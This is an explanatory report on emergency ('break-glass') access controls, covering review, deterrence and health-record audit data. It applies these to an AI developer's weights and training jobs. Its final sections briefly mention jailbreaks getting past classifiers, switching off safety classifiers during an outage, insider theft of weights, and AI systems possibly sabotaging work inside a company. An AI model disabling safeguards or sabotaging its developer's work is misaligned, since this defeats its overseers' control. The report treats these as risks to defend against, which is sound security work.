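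Someone also has to restore any settings changed during the emergency. Microsoft suggests preparing looser sign-in rules that administrators can switch on during an outage. These rules stay on until somebody switches them off, and even then, changes to sign-in rules and group membership can take up to a day to reach every service.

### What outlasts the session

When emergency access expires, the person loses permission to act, but this has no effect on data that has already left the system. Microsoft can remotely wipe company data from a lost or misused device, but only when the device is online. Until then, its holder can read whatever is stored on it.

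New accounts and permissions also remain after access ends, because the system treats them like any others. Google says one reason it restricts open command lines on its production machines is that someone could use one to obtain credentials and gain lasting access. The Capita attackers had done something similar before the company isolated the device.

Whether a job keeps running after an engineer's access expires depends on whose credentials it uses. AWS says that a job started from its command-line tool runs until the user's portal session expires. Sessions last eight hours by default and can last up to seven days. Google gives each production job its own credentials when it starts, so the job doesn't rely on an engineer staying signed in. This suits services that have to run all night, but if an AI developer's systems work the same way, a training job started in a one-hour access window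 could run for weeks.

After an emergency access window expires, someone still has to compare the accounts, permissions, credentials, settings and running jobs with those that existed before it opened, then remove each difference or have it approved separately. The comparison has to include changes made after the window expired, because an account created during the window may have created others since. The person who used the access shouldn't make the comparison.

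This check can't retrieve copied data, but the logs may show what the person copied. AWS's *Security and resiliency considerations* describes TEAM, a sample tool for granting temporary access. By default, TEAM records administrative actions but not the reading of individual files, so a customer who keeps that setting could find every new account and still not know whether anyone had taken the data.

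## Review after use

A post-use review examines whether the emergency access was justified and what the person did with it. An alarm can start this review even if it comes too late to prevent harm. The review can lead to repairs, and people who expect it have a reason not to misuse the access.

### The steps of a review

The reviewer first secures the evidence. Microsoft tells customers to preserve the logs from Entra and other systems whenever an emergency account triggers an alert. The reviewer then determines whether the use was a drill, a real emergency or misuse.

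This decision needs evidence of the emergency from someone other than the person who used the access. AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* recommends linking each request to an event in the organisation's incident-tracking system, and writing down beforehand what counts as an emergency and how staff confirm one. For example, if the sign-in service seems to have failed, administrators might have to check that both the main and the standby service are down. The reviewer can look for records of those checks. An incident ticket alone is weak evidence, because the person who wanted the access may have opened it.

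Next, the reviewer establishes who acted. If the organisation keeps a shared account's password in a digital vault, the vault's log shows which administrator took it out. A name in the log isn't conclusive, and investigators at Google consider whether an outside attacker stole the employee's credentials.

The reviewer then compares the stated reason with the actions in the log. Google's staff attach a reference, such as a bug number or a customer's case number, to an access. According to Barrett and colleagues, software can then check that the payment details a support worker opened belong to the customer whose case she cited. Reasons typed as free text are much harder to check automatically.

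The system should require users to give a reason before it opens access. *Justifying Breaking the Glass* (Eargle, Vance and colleagues, 2012) cites earlier research in which asking people for reasons beforehand changed what they intended to do, while asking afterwards tended to produce confirmation bias. The paper proposes experiments on whether a box for reasons would discourage unwarranted overrides and encourage warranted ones, but reports no results. A reason given beforehand also helps the reviewer because the user can't tailor it to what the log later shows.

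This comparison works best when the log lists specific actions. Barrett and colleagues warn that even a complete transcript of a command-line session can be hard to follow. The reviewer therefore also needs records from other systems, such as the storage system's list of files read and the network's record of data sent out.

A real emergency justifies only the actions it requires. An engineer who opens an emergency account to repair the sign-in service and also reads a colleague's email has exceeded the scope of the access. To judge whether an action was within scope, the reviewer needs a written statement of what the access is for and advice from someone who knows how such a repair normally goes. AWS recommends a separate procedure for each type of failure, which gives the reviewer a narrower standard than general permission to deal with emergencies.

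The reviewer also confirms that cleanup after the access window is complete. Practical 365's *Lifeline or Liability* advises changing an emergency account's password after each use, and a new date on the credential is better evidence of the change than an engineer's assurance.

The written finding should give the evidence, the conclusion and what happens next. Google's investigators distinguish deliberate access from accidents and from access caused by a bug or a wrong setting. They can correct an accident immediately. If they suspect malice, they escalate the case and collect more logs, and in extreme cases they refer it to law enforcement. Reviewers should also be able to record that the evidence was insufficient. Otherwise they may call a use justified only because they couldn't show it was unjustified.

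Finally, the organisation fixes the usual process for making changes if it was too slow. AWS says a common fault is that staff use emergency access because it is easier than sending a change through that process. The reviewer can check for this by looking at earlier uses and at how long the usual process takes. If engineers keep using emergency access for one task, Barrett and colleagues suggest building a safer way to do it into the ordinary tools. This also makes misuse easier to notice, because emergency access is used less often for legitimate work.

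### Who should conduct it

The person who used the access shouldn't review it, and neither should anyone who approved the request, ordered the work or helped open the safe. The organisation should also bar anyone who can alter the logs, and anyone whose pay or promotion depends on the person under review.

These rules exclude many of the people who best understand what happened. Barrett and colleagues say that an auditor needs both context and objectivity, and that the person with the context is usually a teammate or manager. Google often has teams review their own break-glass uses, for example at a weekly meeting, because a colleague may notice that someone keeps opening a resource they don't need. A central group also looks for security breaches, since an attacker who moves between teams may leave only one or two odd events in each.

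Hiring an outside auditor doesn't fully remove the conflict of interest, because the auditor may want the organisation to hire them again. A sensible compromise is for one of the engineer's teammates to explain the technical actions and for someone outside the team to reach the finding. People affected by the access can also help review it. Google gives customers of some cloud services a log of its staff's access to their data, including access during outages. Customers may not understand every entry, but they are independent of the engineer's management.

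### How reviews fail

Sometimes no one reviews a use of emergency access, perhaps because the organisation never assigned anyone to do it. *My Health Record Emergency Access*, by the Australian privacy regulator (OAIC), reports that fewer than 13% of the clinics and pharmacies that answered its survey reviewed their access logs. An organisation can detect this failure by comparing the number of uses in the system's log with the number of findings on file.

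Counting findings won't reveal a reviewer who accepts every stated reason without checking it. Barrett and colleagues warn that audits can become rubber stamps, and a rubber-stamp review may produce much the same paperwork as a careful one. One way to test a reviewer is to run an unannounced drill in which the stated reason for access doesn't match what the person did, and see whether the reviewer notices.

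A review can also find misuse that nobody then acts on. Managers may want to keep a valuable engineer or avoid embarrassment. In the Australian survey, only six of the 16 organisations that had found potential or actual misuse said they had told the system's operator, as the law required. Better logs won't help with this, so the reviewer needs the power to act or a duty to report to someone who has it.

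### The deterrence condition

Suppose a person stands to gain *B* from misusing emergency access. Let *a* be the chance that someone reviews the use, *s* the chance that the review recognises the misuse and leads to action, and *P* the penalty, in the same units as *B*. The expected penalty is *a* × *s* × *P*, so the prospect of review deters someone who weighs gains against losses if

*a* × *s* × *P* > *B*, or equivalently *P* > *B* / (*a* × *s*).

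If the organisation reviews every use and acts on half the misuse it reviews, *a* = 1 and *s* = 0.5, so the penalty must exceed twice the benefit. If it reviews only one use in ten, *a* = 0.1 and the penalty must exceed twenty times the benefit. The penalty for ordinary snooping can be that large. If a nurse could sell a celebrity's record for £1,000, the penalty would have to cost her more than £20,000, and losing her job and licence probably would.

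If no review takes place, *a* is zero, and if reviewers believe every excuse or nobody acts on their findings, *s* is close to zero. No realistic penalty can make up for either.

An organisation should tell its staff about the reviews, because people respond to how likely they think they are to be caught. Vance, Lowry and Eggett, in *Using Accountability to Reduce Access Policy Violations in Information Systems*, found that making people identifiable and aware of logging and audits substantially reduced their intention to break access rules. Their evidence comes from a survey, and what people say they intend may differ from what they do at work.

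Harsh penalties can also deter honest use. If a review wrongly punishes an honest use with probability *f*, the user's expected penalty is *a* × *f* × *P*. When the organisation sets *P* at the minimum needed to deter abuse, this equals *B* × *f* / *s*. The organisation can reduce this figure by reviewing uses more accurately, but not by reviewing more of them. Deterring honest use matters most in hospitals, where a doctor's caution can harm a patient.

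### Choosing what to inspect

Reviewers who can't examine everything have to choose, and employees may learn how they choose. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, model this as a game between a defender, such as a hospital, and an adversary, such as an employee. The hospital has several targets to inspect, such as accesses to patient records, but can inspect only one. It commits to a probability of inspecting each target and to a penalty. The employee knows these and violates the target with the best expected return. For target *i*, that return is

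*p*ᵢ(*A*ᵢ − *x*) + (1 − *p*ᵢ)*U*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the chance of inspection, *x* the penalty, *U*ᵢ what the employee gets without an inspection, and *A*ᵢ what he gets with one, before the penalty. If he keeps the same benefit *B* either way, this reduces to *B* − *p*ᵢ*x*. The inspection then deters him when *p*ᵢ*x* exceeds *B*, which is the deterrence condition with *s* = 1.

Suppose misusing one access is worth £10,000 to a dishonest employee and misusing another is worth £2,000, and the hospital can inspect only one of them. If it chooses by tossing a coin, the penalty must exceed £20,000 to deter both violations. If it chooses at random but inspects the more valuable one five times out of six, a penalty above £12,000 is enough. Neither access is safe to misuse, because either might be inspected.

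In the model, severe penalties create a fearful workplace, which harms the hospital whether or not it punishes anyone, so its best strategy may tolerate some violations. That strategy is difficult to calculate because it depends on the penalty multiplied by the chance of inspection. The paper's main result is an algorithm that runs in a reasonable time and gets as close to the best strategy as the user wants.

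The model's assumptions about the auditor are generous. Inspecting a violation always exposes it, and the auditor sticks to the announced probabilities and penalty. The auditor also wants to find violations, because those it misses come to light through outsiders such as journalists and do the organisation more harm. A real reviewer may be fooled, or may hope that an embarrassing case never comes out. The employee in the model also can't change the log or put pressure on the auditor.

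*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) models several inspectors, each of whom can examine only some of the targets. One example is a manager who audits only her direct reports. Suppose five of them have each used emergency access and she has time to inspect one use. The average chance of inspection is then at most one in five, even if reviewers in other departments are idle. If no inspector has authority over a particular person, that person's chance of inspection is zero.

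### Reviewing every use or a sample

An organisation can review every use of emergency access if such uses are rare. If its emergency accounts are used ten times a year, including drills, and each review takes a whole day, the reviews take ten working days a year. That is little work for raising *a* to 1. Adkins, Beyer and colleagues (2021), in *Google系统架构解密*, the Chinese edition of their handbook, call for a prompt audit of every emergency software deployment. They also advise keeping such deployments rare, because reviewers may be unable to tell malicious uses from legitimate ones if there are too many.

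Overrides are harder to review in full. Reviewing the Porto hospital's 14 overrides a week for genetic reports would take less than five hours at 20 minutes each, but a large hospital that allows overrides on all its records could have far more. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019) considers an auditor who can investigate only some of the day's alerts. As each alert arrives, the system chooses whether to warn the user that the access may be investigated, and a warned user can then proceed or quit. A warning can therefore stop some misuse without taking any of the auditor's time.

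Reviewing a random sample of uses works much better against repeated misuse than against a single act. Suppose reviewers examine 10% of uses and catch half the misuse they examine. Someone who snoops ten times has about a 40% chance of getting caught, while someone who misuses access once has a 5% chance. Copying a model's weights may take only one use, so an AI developer should review every use of emergency access that could reach the weights.

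When overrides are frequent, software can check every use against the case number cited for it. Reviewers can then examine all the mismatches and a random sample of the rest. The sample is necessary because a dishonest user may cite a genuine case.

### When the penalty cannot deter

Even perfect review deters misuse only if the penalty exceeds the benefit. An employer can dismiss and sue an employee, and a court may imprison them, but these penalties have limits. *Audit Games* also caps the penalty. The benefit may have no limit, and it could exceed the maximum penalty for someone who expects a fortune from selling a model's weights or believes that copying them serves a vital cause.

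Deterrence also fails if the user can prevent the penalty. They might leave the country, or have authority over the people who would punish them. If a user has a nine in ten chance of blocking any action against them, *s* falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The penalty must then exceed twenty times the benefit even if the organisation reviews every use, the same as if it reviewed only one use in ten with *s* at 0.5.

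The condition also leaves out harm to others. An employee might accept a modest bribe for data whose loss would be catastrophic, and a mistake can do the same damage without benefiting anyone.

*Managing Information Access in Data-Rich Enterprises with Escalation and Incentives* (Zhao and Johnson, 2010) proposes letting employees extend their own access, much as Povey did, but relies on audits and penalties instead of on undoing the damage. *A Longer Leash*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports that Zhao and Johnson think this suits much of a company's information, but that they caution against using it for the most sensitive. An AI developer's model weights surely belong in that category, so emergency access to them needs controls that work before anyone can make a copy.

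## What audits of real emergency access have found

The best published counts of emergency access come from health care, where public auditors and researchers have examined the logs of hospitals and of a national record system. The counts show how often staff override a refusal, and some show how often anyone checks afterwards. They are much weaker evidence on misuse, because most of the accesses had not been investigated to determine whether they were improper.

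### Australia's national health record

Nine in ten Australians have a My Health Record, an online summary of their medical information. By default, any registered clinic, pharmacy or hospital involved in a patient's care can open the record. Patients can restrict access by setting a code, but staff can override it if there is a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety. The Australian Digital Health Agency (ADHA), which runs the system, rated the inherent privacy risk of this override as very high.

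The Australian National Audit Office examined the emergency override in My Health Record, the national health record system, in 2019. Staff used it 80 times in July 2018 and 205 times in March 2019, when it made up about 0.1% of all access to the system. Some growth is unsurprising, because between those months the government started giving a record to everyone who didn't opt out. But only 8.2% of the uses were on records whose owners had set extra access controls, so the rest had no such controls to override.

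The figure of over 90% measures needless use, which isn't necessarily snooping. ANAO took it as a sign that staff needed more training. Depending on the clinic's software, the override can appear as a button, a checkbox or an item in a drop-down list, so staff could easily choose it by mistake. If they were treating the patient, they could have opened the same record in the normal way.

The remaining 8.2% of uses were on records that patients had locked with an access code. These could include improper uses, since a snooper needs the override to read a locked record. Only about 0.1% of records had a code, so staff used the override on locked records roughly 80 times as often as they would have if they had picked records at random. Some staff were therefore probably using it deliberately to get past a code, but the figures don't show whether they had an emergency.

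ANAO didn't examine any individual records, so it couldn't settle the question. ADHA had asked organisations to explain each use in writing. Some never replied, and some of the replies pointed to a possible breach of the law. ADHA's written procedure for monitoring emergency access didn't cover what to do with the replies. At the time of the audit, neither ADHA nor the organisations had reported any of these cases to the privacy regulator, OAIC.

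The Australian Digital Health Agency gave the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) A$3.6 million under an agreement that ran from October 2017 to June 2019. The agreement included at least four privacy assessments of the My Health Record system and a related service, but OAIC completed none of them in that time.

### What the clinics knew

OAIC later assessed the override and published the results in June 2024. It sent a survey to 150 general practice clinics and 150 pharmacies that had used the override at least once in 2022, according to ADHA's logs. Of these, 272 answered at least part of it.

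Because of how OAIC chose the organisations, it already knew how often each one's staff had used the override in 2022. When it asked them, 145 of the 222 that answered (65%) said their staff hadn't used it at all. Only 37 (17%) gave the right number, and 76% gave one that was too low.

The organisations' own records were little better. Only 28% said they recorded each use of emergency access, and all but one of those had apparently missed some. Of the 89 organisations with a policy on what records to keep, almost half didn't keep them. Fewer than 13% of respondents reviewed their access logs, so the chance of review, which deterrence depends on, is close to zero at most clinics unless ADHA follows up.

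The 16 organisations that had found actual or possible misuse had to report it to both OAIC and ADHA. Only five said they had told OAIC, and OAIC could confirm only three of those reports. Sixteen is a small number to generalise from. Few organisations had looked for misuse, so the low number that found it isn't reassuring. Some organisations began reviewing their past uses of emergency access only because of the survey, and found cases that may have been inappropriate.

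The most common reason staff used the override, given by 95 organisations in the survey, was a serious threat to a patient whose consent they couldn't reasonably get. Another 65 said the patient had consented, which may make the access lawful but doesn't make it an emergency. Some people had used the override to open their own records. Only 14 organisations (5%) gave no lawful reason. OAIC reports that over 63% chose none of the reasons the override is meant for, but this figure probably includes the 84 that said they didn't use it.

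Most of these answers are self-reported, and OAIC didn't ask for documents to support them. It chose the sample partly to include organisations with high privacy risks, so the percentages may not hold for all clinics and pharmacies. Public hospitals, which may use the override more, are outside its jurisdiction. The 65% figure is the most reliable because OAIC could compare the answers with ADHA's logs.

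Staff across Australia used My Health Record's emergency override 6,557 times in 2022, about 546 times a month, compared with 205 times in March 2019. The 2022 total is probably a poor guide to current use. The Medical Republic's *Clinicians swarm My Health Record for clinical reports* cites ADHA figures showing that clinicians' views of imaging reports rose 866% between May 2023 and August 2026. Biometric Update's *Data breaches of Australia’s health records drop 50% after passkey adoption* reports that OAIC received 18 breach notifications about the system in 2024–25. But these cover breaches of every kind, and an organisation that never checks its logs will detect few breaches to report.

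### Norwegian hospitals

In Australia, staff seldom need the override because their normal permissions are broad. Staff in Norwegian hospitals needed it more often. Their normal access generally depended on their role and department, but patients move between departments and their care is hard to predict.

Staff who were refused access to a record could get past the refusal in two ways. The first was a general exception, meant for legitimate work that the rules had failed to anticipate. Staff chose a reason from a list, and the record opened. The second was an override for real emergencies, which had more safeguards. Users typically had to give a reason, retype their password and repeat the process for different parts of the record. Under a national code of practice, hospitals were to follow up every emergency use.

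Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, analysed the access logs of a hospital record system. They found that staff used exceptions to the access rules too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. They also concluded that auditing the log for misuse was infeasible, because it was huge and many of the reasons recorded in it were standard phrases or uninformative.

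Rostad later counted exceptions at eight hospitals in central Norway. Hystad's master's thesis, *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (2014), reports that in one month staff used the general exception 54,096 times and the emergency override 67 times. Hystad gives these as 17% and 0.07% of all record openings, but those percentages imply different totals, about 318,000 and 96,000 openings, so the counts are safer to rely on.

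Hystad also obtained figures from Sørlandet, a hospital trust in southern Norway with about 6,600 users. In August and September 2013, staff there opened records through an exception 33,577 times, for these reasons:

| Reason chosen | Record openings |
|---|---|
| Internal control or quality assurance | 10,031 |
| Enquiry from the patient's clinician | 6,733 |
| Follow-up work | 4,844 |
| Document requests from public bodies, legal bodies and insurers | 4,375 |
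| Enquiry from the patient | 3,091 |
| Other non-emergency reasons | 4,323 |
| Emergency | 180 |

Only about one use in 190 was for an emergency. Most of the others were for ordinary work that a hospital should expect, such as answering an insurer's letter. The 588 secretaries used exceptions an average of 19.9 times each, compared with 7.6 for senior doctors, and accounted for about a third of all uses.

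At 20 minutes each, reviewing all 33,577 uses would take about 11,200 hours, which is full-time work for about 37 people over the two months if each works 150 hours a month. Reviewing the 180 emergency uses would take only 60 hours, so a separate emergency override keeps that part of the log small enough to review. But it does not address misuse of the general exception. If a dishonest employee chose "quality assurance" as the reason, that use would be one of 10,031, and the reason is so vague that a reviewer could hardly disprove it.

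In an earlier study at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, about a third of the most frequent users of the exception didn't deliberately choose a reason for using it. Of 17 frequent users interviewed, about half found the screen irritating and the rest said that you get used to it, so by then the screen could hardly have worked as a warning.

### Changing the permissions

Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), concludes that hospitals should fit permissions to how care is delivered. Norway was already moving toward this with decision-based access, in which a decision to treat a patient gives the staff involved permission to open the record. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* compared this with role-based access in a simulation and found that a large hospital with role-based access couldn't fully audit its exceptions, and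 that checking even a few percent of them would take a lot of work. Decision-based access would probably help.

Sørlandet recorded the 33,577 exceptions after switching to decision-based access in October 2012, which was supposed to be an improvement. Hystad gives no count from before the switch, so exceptions may have fallen, but staff were still using more than 16,000 a month. The staff Hystad surveyed complained that the system granted too little access automatically and that the list of reasons was too short, although it already included four of the six reasons Rostad had recommended adding.

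Sørlandet also gave staff broader permissions than it had originally wanted, partly because staff found the exceptions cumbersome. Broader permissions reduce the number of exceptions, but an employee who can already open a record doesn't need an exception to snoop on it. A drop in exceptions could therefore mean that permissions fit the work better or that the hospital has stopped restricting access.

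### When the alarm stops carrying information

An alarm is informative if improper access sets it off much more often than honest access does. Bayes' rule gives the exact relationship:

odds that an alarmed access is improper = odds that any access is improper × P(alarm | improper) / P(alarm | honest).

Suppose that one record opening in 10,000 is improper, and that about 17% of honest openings go through an exception, as might happen in a hospital like those in central Norway. Even if every improper opening also goes through an exception, misuse is only about six times as common among exceptions as among all openings (1 / 0.17), or about one exception in 1,700. A reviewer who checked ten exceptions each working day would see a case of misuse about once every eight months, and might well stop expecting any.

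In Australia, only about 0.1% of openings used the override. If every improper opening used it, improper openings could be up to 1,000 times as likely as proper ones to involve the override. About one use in 11 would then be improper, which is well worth a reviewer's time. But a dishonest employee at a clinic that treats the patient can usually open the record without the override, because very few patients set a code. If only one improper opening in 1,000 needs the override, improper openings are no more likely than proper ones to involve it, and reviewers would do as well by picking openings at random.

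The override alarm therefore works best when honest staff rarely need the override and dishonest staff can't misuse their access without it. If routine permissions are too narrow, honest work sets off so many alarms that misuse is hard to spot, and if they are too broad, misuse may not set off the alarm.

### Searching the logs with software

Hospitals can also try to make a large log manageable by having software remove the accesses that have an obvious explanation, as Fabbri and LeFevre propose in *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011). For example, an appointment with a patient explains why a doctor opened that patient's record. A person then needs to check only the accesses the software can't explain. According to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026), a review of such methods, this approach could explain over 94% of accesses.

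The accesses left unexplained can still be far too many for people to check. The University of Michigan's health system collected over 4 million log records in a single week. If 6% of them had no explanation, people would have to check over 240,000. An explanation also doesn't prove that an access was proper, since a doctor who has an appointment with a patient can look up something unrelated to it.

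Audits can also search for unusual behaviour. Hystad describes a pilot at Oslo University Hospital in which software analysed about 7.3 million record openings and gave 150 especially high scores. The hospital passed 29 to department heads for follow-up. Yet in two Norwegian surveys, between 13.6% and 17.6% of users admitted reading confidential information without a professional reason. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the surveys counted people and the pilot counted openings, but Hystad thought the gap large enough to investigate. It may exist because snooping often looks like normal work.

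Results from simulations are more encouraging. In *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021) tested several detection methods on simulated logs, and in the best cases 99.8% of the accesses they flagged were malicious. Real snooping may be harder to recognise.

Monitoring can also discourage legitimate access. In one of the Norwegian surveys, 14.7% of respondents agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading something they should have read for their work.

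### What applies to a technology company

None of these counts comes from a technology company, where far fewer people have emergency access and most of them are experts. A company whose engineers use it ten times a year can review every use, which Sørlandet couldn't do. Experts are also less likely to choose an override because they misunderstood a checkbox. If they use one needlessly, the more likely reasons are that the normal process is slow or that they have something to hide.

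However, the reviews are harder to learn from when there are few emergency uses. If a quarter of all uses were improper and the reviewer recognised every one, there would still be about a 6% chance that ten uses in a row were proper. A year in which reviewers find no improper use is therefore weak evidence that the company has no problem. Software that looks for unusual behaviour would also have too few past uses to learn what is normal.

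Hystad notes that hospitals allow access when in doubt, while most other safety-critical systems, such as those for railway signals and nuclear plants, deny it. A technology company can usually deny it too, because most of its emergencies cause financial losses rather than deaths.

Patients can help hospitals catch misuse. Australians can see which organisations have opened their record and can ask for a text message when someone uses emergency access. Norwegian patients can ask to see the log. A company's source code or model weights have no equivalent of the patient, so unless the company gives an outsider access to the log, only its own staff can notice misuse.

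The Norwegian problem could easily arise at a company. If a normal software release takes a day and engineers often need to fix something within an hour, they will routinely use the emergency route, even if they are experts. The company can detect this by tracking the share of releases that take that route, without judging whether each one was justified. Speeding up the normal process would lower that share. Giving everyone broader permissions would also lower it, but would remove the control on access.

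The Australian experience suggests that someone other than the users should keep the log. OAIC could show that 145 organisations were wrong about their own use only because ADHA had a separate record. Ignoring a reviewer's questions, as some organisations ignored ADHA's, should also have consequences. A hospital might hesitate to suspend a doctor's override over unanswered questions, because the next patient could need it. A company can usually suspend an engineer's emergency access until the engineer explains the last use, provided that someone else can respond to an outage in the meantime.

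## Emergency access to training and weights at an AI developer

An AI developer would normally want someone to approve reading the weights, starting a training job, moving weights out of the protected network, or putting a model into use. An emergency can create pressure to skip any of these approvals. But most outages call for a restart or a return to an earlier version, and neither requires permission to train a model or take a copy of the weights.

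### What an outage calls for

It is usually a program that reads the weights. A server that answers users' questions loads them under its own permissions when it starts, so no engineer has to open the files. If the server crashes, an engineer restarts it and it loads the weights again. If she suspects that the files are damaged, software can calculate a checksum, a short fingerprint of each file, and compare it with one taken when the file was good. She might need direct access if the storage system has failed, because the permissions needed to repair it often include permission to read what it holds. This is a reason for emergency access to weights, but only to repair them where they are stored.

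Training jobs also crash, particularly large ones that run on thousands of chips for weeks. Idle chips are expensive, so the engineer on duty at night will want to restart the job immediately. Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model, and a restarted job continues from the latest one with the same code, data and settings that someone approved when the job began. A new fine-tune has different data or a different aim, and running one wouldn't restart the crashed job.

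If a data centre loses power, the developer may want to serve its users from somewhere else. If it has already placed a copy of the weights at a second approved site, it only has to redirect users there. Otherwise someone has to copy the weights in a hurry, probably with fewer checks than usual.

When a new version of a model gives dangerous answers or keeps crashing, engineers can go back to the previous version, which the company has already tested and approved. The decision is harder when the model works but a safeguard around it fails. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's classifiers, which are separate models that check users' requests and the main model's answers and block a narrow range of harmful material. If a classifier failure took down a company's service, an engineer might be able to restore it at once by switching the classifiers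 off. This may be the most tempting bypass of all because it would end the outage. It would be safer to send users to a less capable model that doesn't need the classifiers, or to stop answering until the classifiers are working again.

These repairs all return the system to a state that somebody has already approved, and a company could write this limit into its access rules. In an emergency, one engineer could move the system to any approved combination of model, code, data and location, and could stop anything that is running. Everything else would still need a second person, however bad the outage. Software can check most requests against the set of approved combinations, which is easier than judging whether an emergency is real.

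The rule has to allow some changes, because a job may need to restart on fewer machines or with a correction to the code that crashed it. Letting engineers change the number of machines is fairly harmless, but letting them change the training data or the starting model would let someone pass off a new fine-tune as a restart. The risk of a code correction is somewhere between the two. A colleague can read a short correction in a few minutes, so the company can require a review even at night. The company also has to remove old entries from *A*, because an earlier version of a model may have a weakness that later versions fixed.

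### Harder cases

Suppose a company discovers that a simple trick makes its released model give detailed help with weapons, and every hour matters. The company can withdraw the model, send users to a less capable one or make its classifiers stricter. These options are all quicker than training the model further, though that might be the best permanent repair. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), an earlier edition of its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, lists similar measures for a model that needs stronger safeguards than the company has ready. When someone finds a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards, Anthropic aims to strengthen its classifiers within days to weeks. Asking a colleague for approval would not seriously delay work that takes that long.

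A second approval also adds little delay when a fine-tune is the right repair. If the job takes ten hours to run and test, and finding an approver takes 30 minutes, the approval adds 5% to the repair time. The approver can read the proposal while the engineers prepare the data.

The case for skipping approval would be stronger if hospitals or power companies depended on the model, so that people could die if it were withdrawn, and no earlier version was safe either. Even then, the company should ask for approval before fine-tuning the model, because a hurried change that nobody has reviewed could easily make it worse. The company would need approvers on call who could answer within minutes.

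If attackers are inside the network, cutting its outside connections and cancelling stolen credentials would usually protect the weights better than moving them somewhere safe. A transfer creates another copy and opens a fast route out of the network while the attackers are still in it, and the original stays behind unless someone deletes it. If the attackers are about to reach the files anyway, the company can delete them, provided it has another copy.

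Moving the weights may be right if the attackers are destroying data and the threatened copy is the only one. A company can avoid having to move them by keeping an encrypted backup at a separate site and splitting the key among several custodians. If it also wants an emergency export route, it can choose the destination in advance and encrypt the copy so that only a quorum can open it. One engineer could then start the transfer but would need others to decrypt the copy.

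Stopping a training job is the only action that a single person should always be able to take. A mistaken stop wastes time and money, but engineers can restart the job from its last checkpoint. The right to stop a job shouldn't include the right to delete it or its checkpoints.

The argument that emergency access should allow only restarts, rollbacks and stops is therefore strong. An urgent fine-tune needs quick approval rather than emergency access, and a company that keeps good backups should almost never need to export weights urgently.

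### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) called for "two-party control", its name for multi-party authorization, over all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy the most advanced models. Employees would need a coworker's approval for just-in-time access to the most critical systems, instead of having standing access. Anthropic was implementing the control at the time and argued that even new AI labs without a large company's resources could do the same.

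By May 2025, Anthropic had automated the process for granting temporary access to model weights. An employee who needs access must sign in with a physical security key, give a justification and obtain a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Google has a similar arrangement for its production systems.

The 2025 description is narrower than the 2023 proposal because it covers access to weights but not the start of a training job. Anthropic described extra reviews of some code changes and mandatory cryptographic signatures that tie each change to an author. It used its model Claude to help review routine changes. Code review makes it harder to tamper with training software, but it doesn't necessarily cover the data that a particular job uses.

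None of these documents describes emergency access to the weights, and neither does Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. Version 2.2 committed the company to prepare and rehearse procedures for a security incident involving weights, but it set no rules on who may access what during one.

An emergency path may exist even though none has been published. In May 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its future work, so some exceptions existed at the time. It didn't explain what they were, who had approved them or whether any gave access to the weights. Anthropic has a good reason to keep these details private, since they would help an attacker. But outsiders can't tell whether the two-person rule has an exception that lets one person act alone.

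Anthropic published a longer list of weight controls in its August 2026 risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on the security blog ai.rud.is, counts ten. They include egress limits, two-party approval, network segmentation, limits on where cloud storage may hold the weights, and a requirement that privileged cloud users reauthenticate every hour. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten and did not identify which six. The redacted caveats may include an emergency exception, but they could just as well concern something else.

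The hourly check limits how long a stolen session lasts. It does less against an authorised insider, who can sign in again.

In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic says it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities by 1 January 2027. AI would search the records for security threats and for concerning behaviour by human and AI insiders. If the records are complete, a reviewer could see every training job that someone started during an emergency, without relying on that person to report them. This would make post-use review much stronger, but it wouldn't stop anyone from copying weights.

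Anthropic also plans a wider security upgrade against attempts to compromise the weights or the training process, and aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. It describes the goals in its roadmap as public goals on which it will grade its progress, rather than hard commitments.

Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. This could reveal that someone had deployed a different model without approval, but it couldn't detect a copied model running on a system that doesn't use the check.

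These documents come from one company, and other developers may handle emergencies differently. Version 2.2 pointed to *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, for outside guidance. Version 3.4 uses RAND's security level SL4 as a rough standard for protecting the most dangerous models from well-resourced attackers, and deals with insiders separately.

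### Who counts as an insider

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to protect certain models against most attempts to steal their weights, and listed "internal employees" among the potential attackers. In a footnote, Anthropic promised robust controls against "basic" insider risk but put "sophisticated" insiders and those compromised by a foreign state out of scope.

The footnote defines a basic insider as someone with neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has persistent access to those systems or "can request time-limited access" to them. The terms therefore describe a person's permissions, not their skill. An expert hacker in the accounts department who can't request access counts as a basic insider.

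Anyone entitled to use emergency access to those systems would also count as sophisticated, so Anthropic could meet its own security standard without showing that its controls would stop such a person. Anthropic does still have controls on these people, since two-party control applies to exactly the employees who can request access.

Anthropic gave its reasons in a changelog, which version 3.4 reproduces. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it was mainly concerned that many people might gain access to an unguarded model. It thought a jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this, and judged that the relatively few employees who might be capable of theft didn't significantly affect the risk. For automated AI research, it was mainly concerned that AI systems might sabotage work inside the company, which generally doesn't require stealing weights.

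The argument about numbers is strongest when a thief keeps the copy private and does little with it. If an employee published the weights, a single theft would give many people an unguarded model. The argument also doesn't cover an insider who wants a powerful model for his own purposes, because one user is enough to cause that harm.

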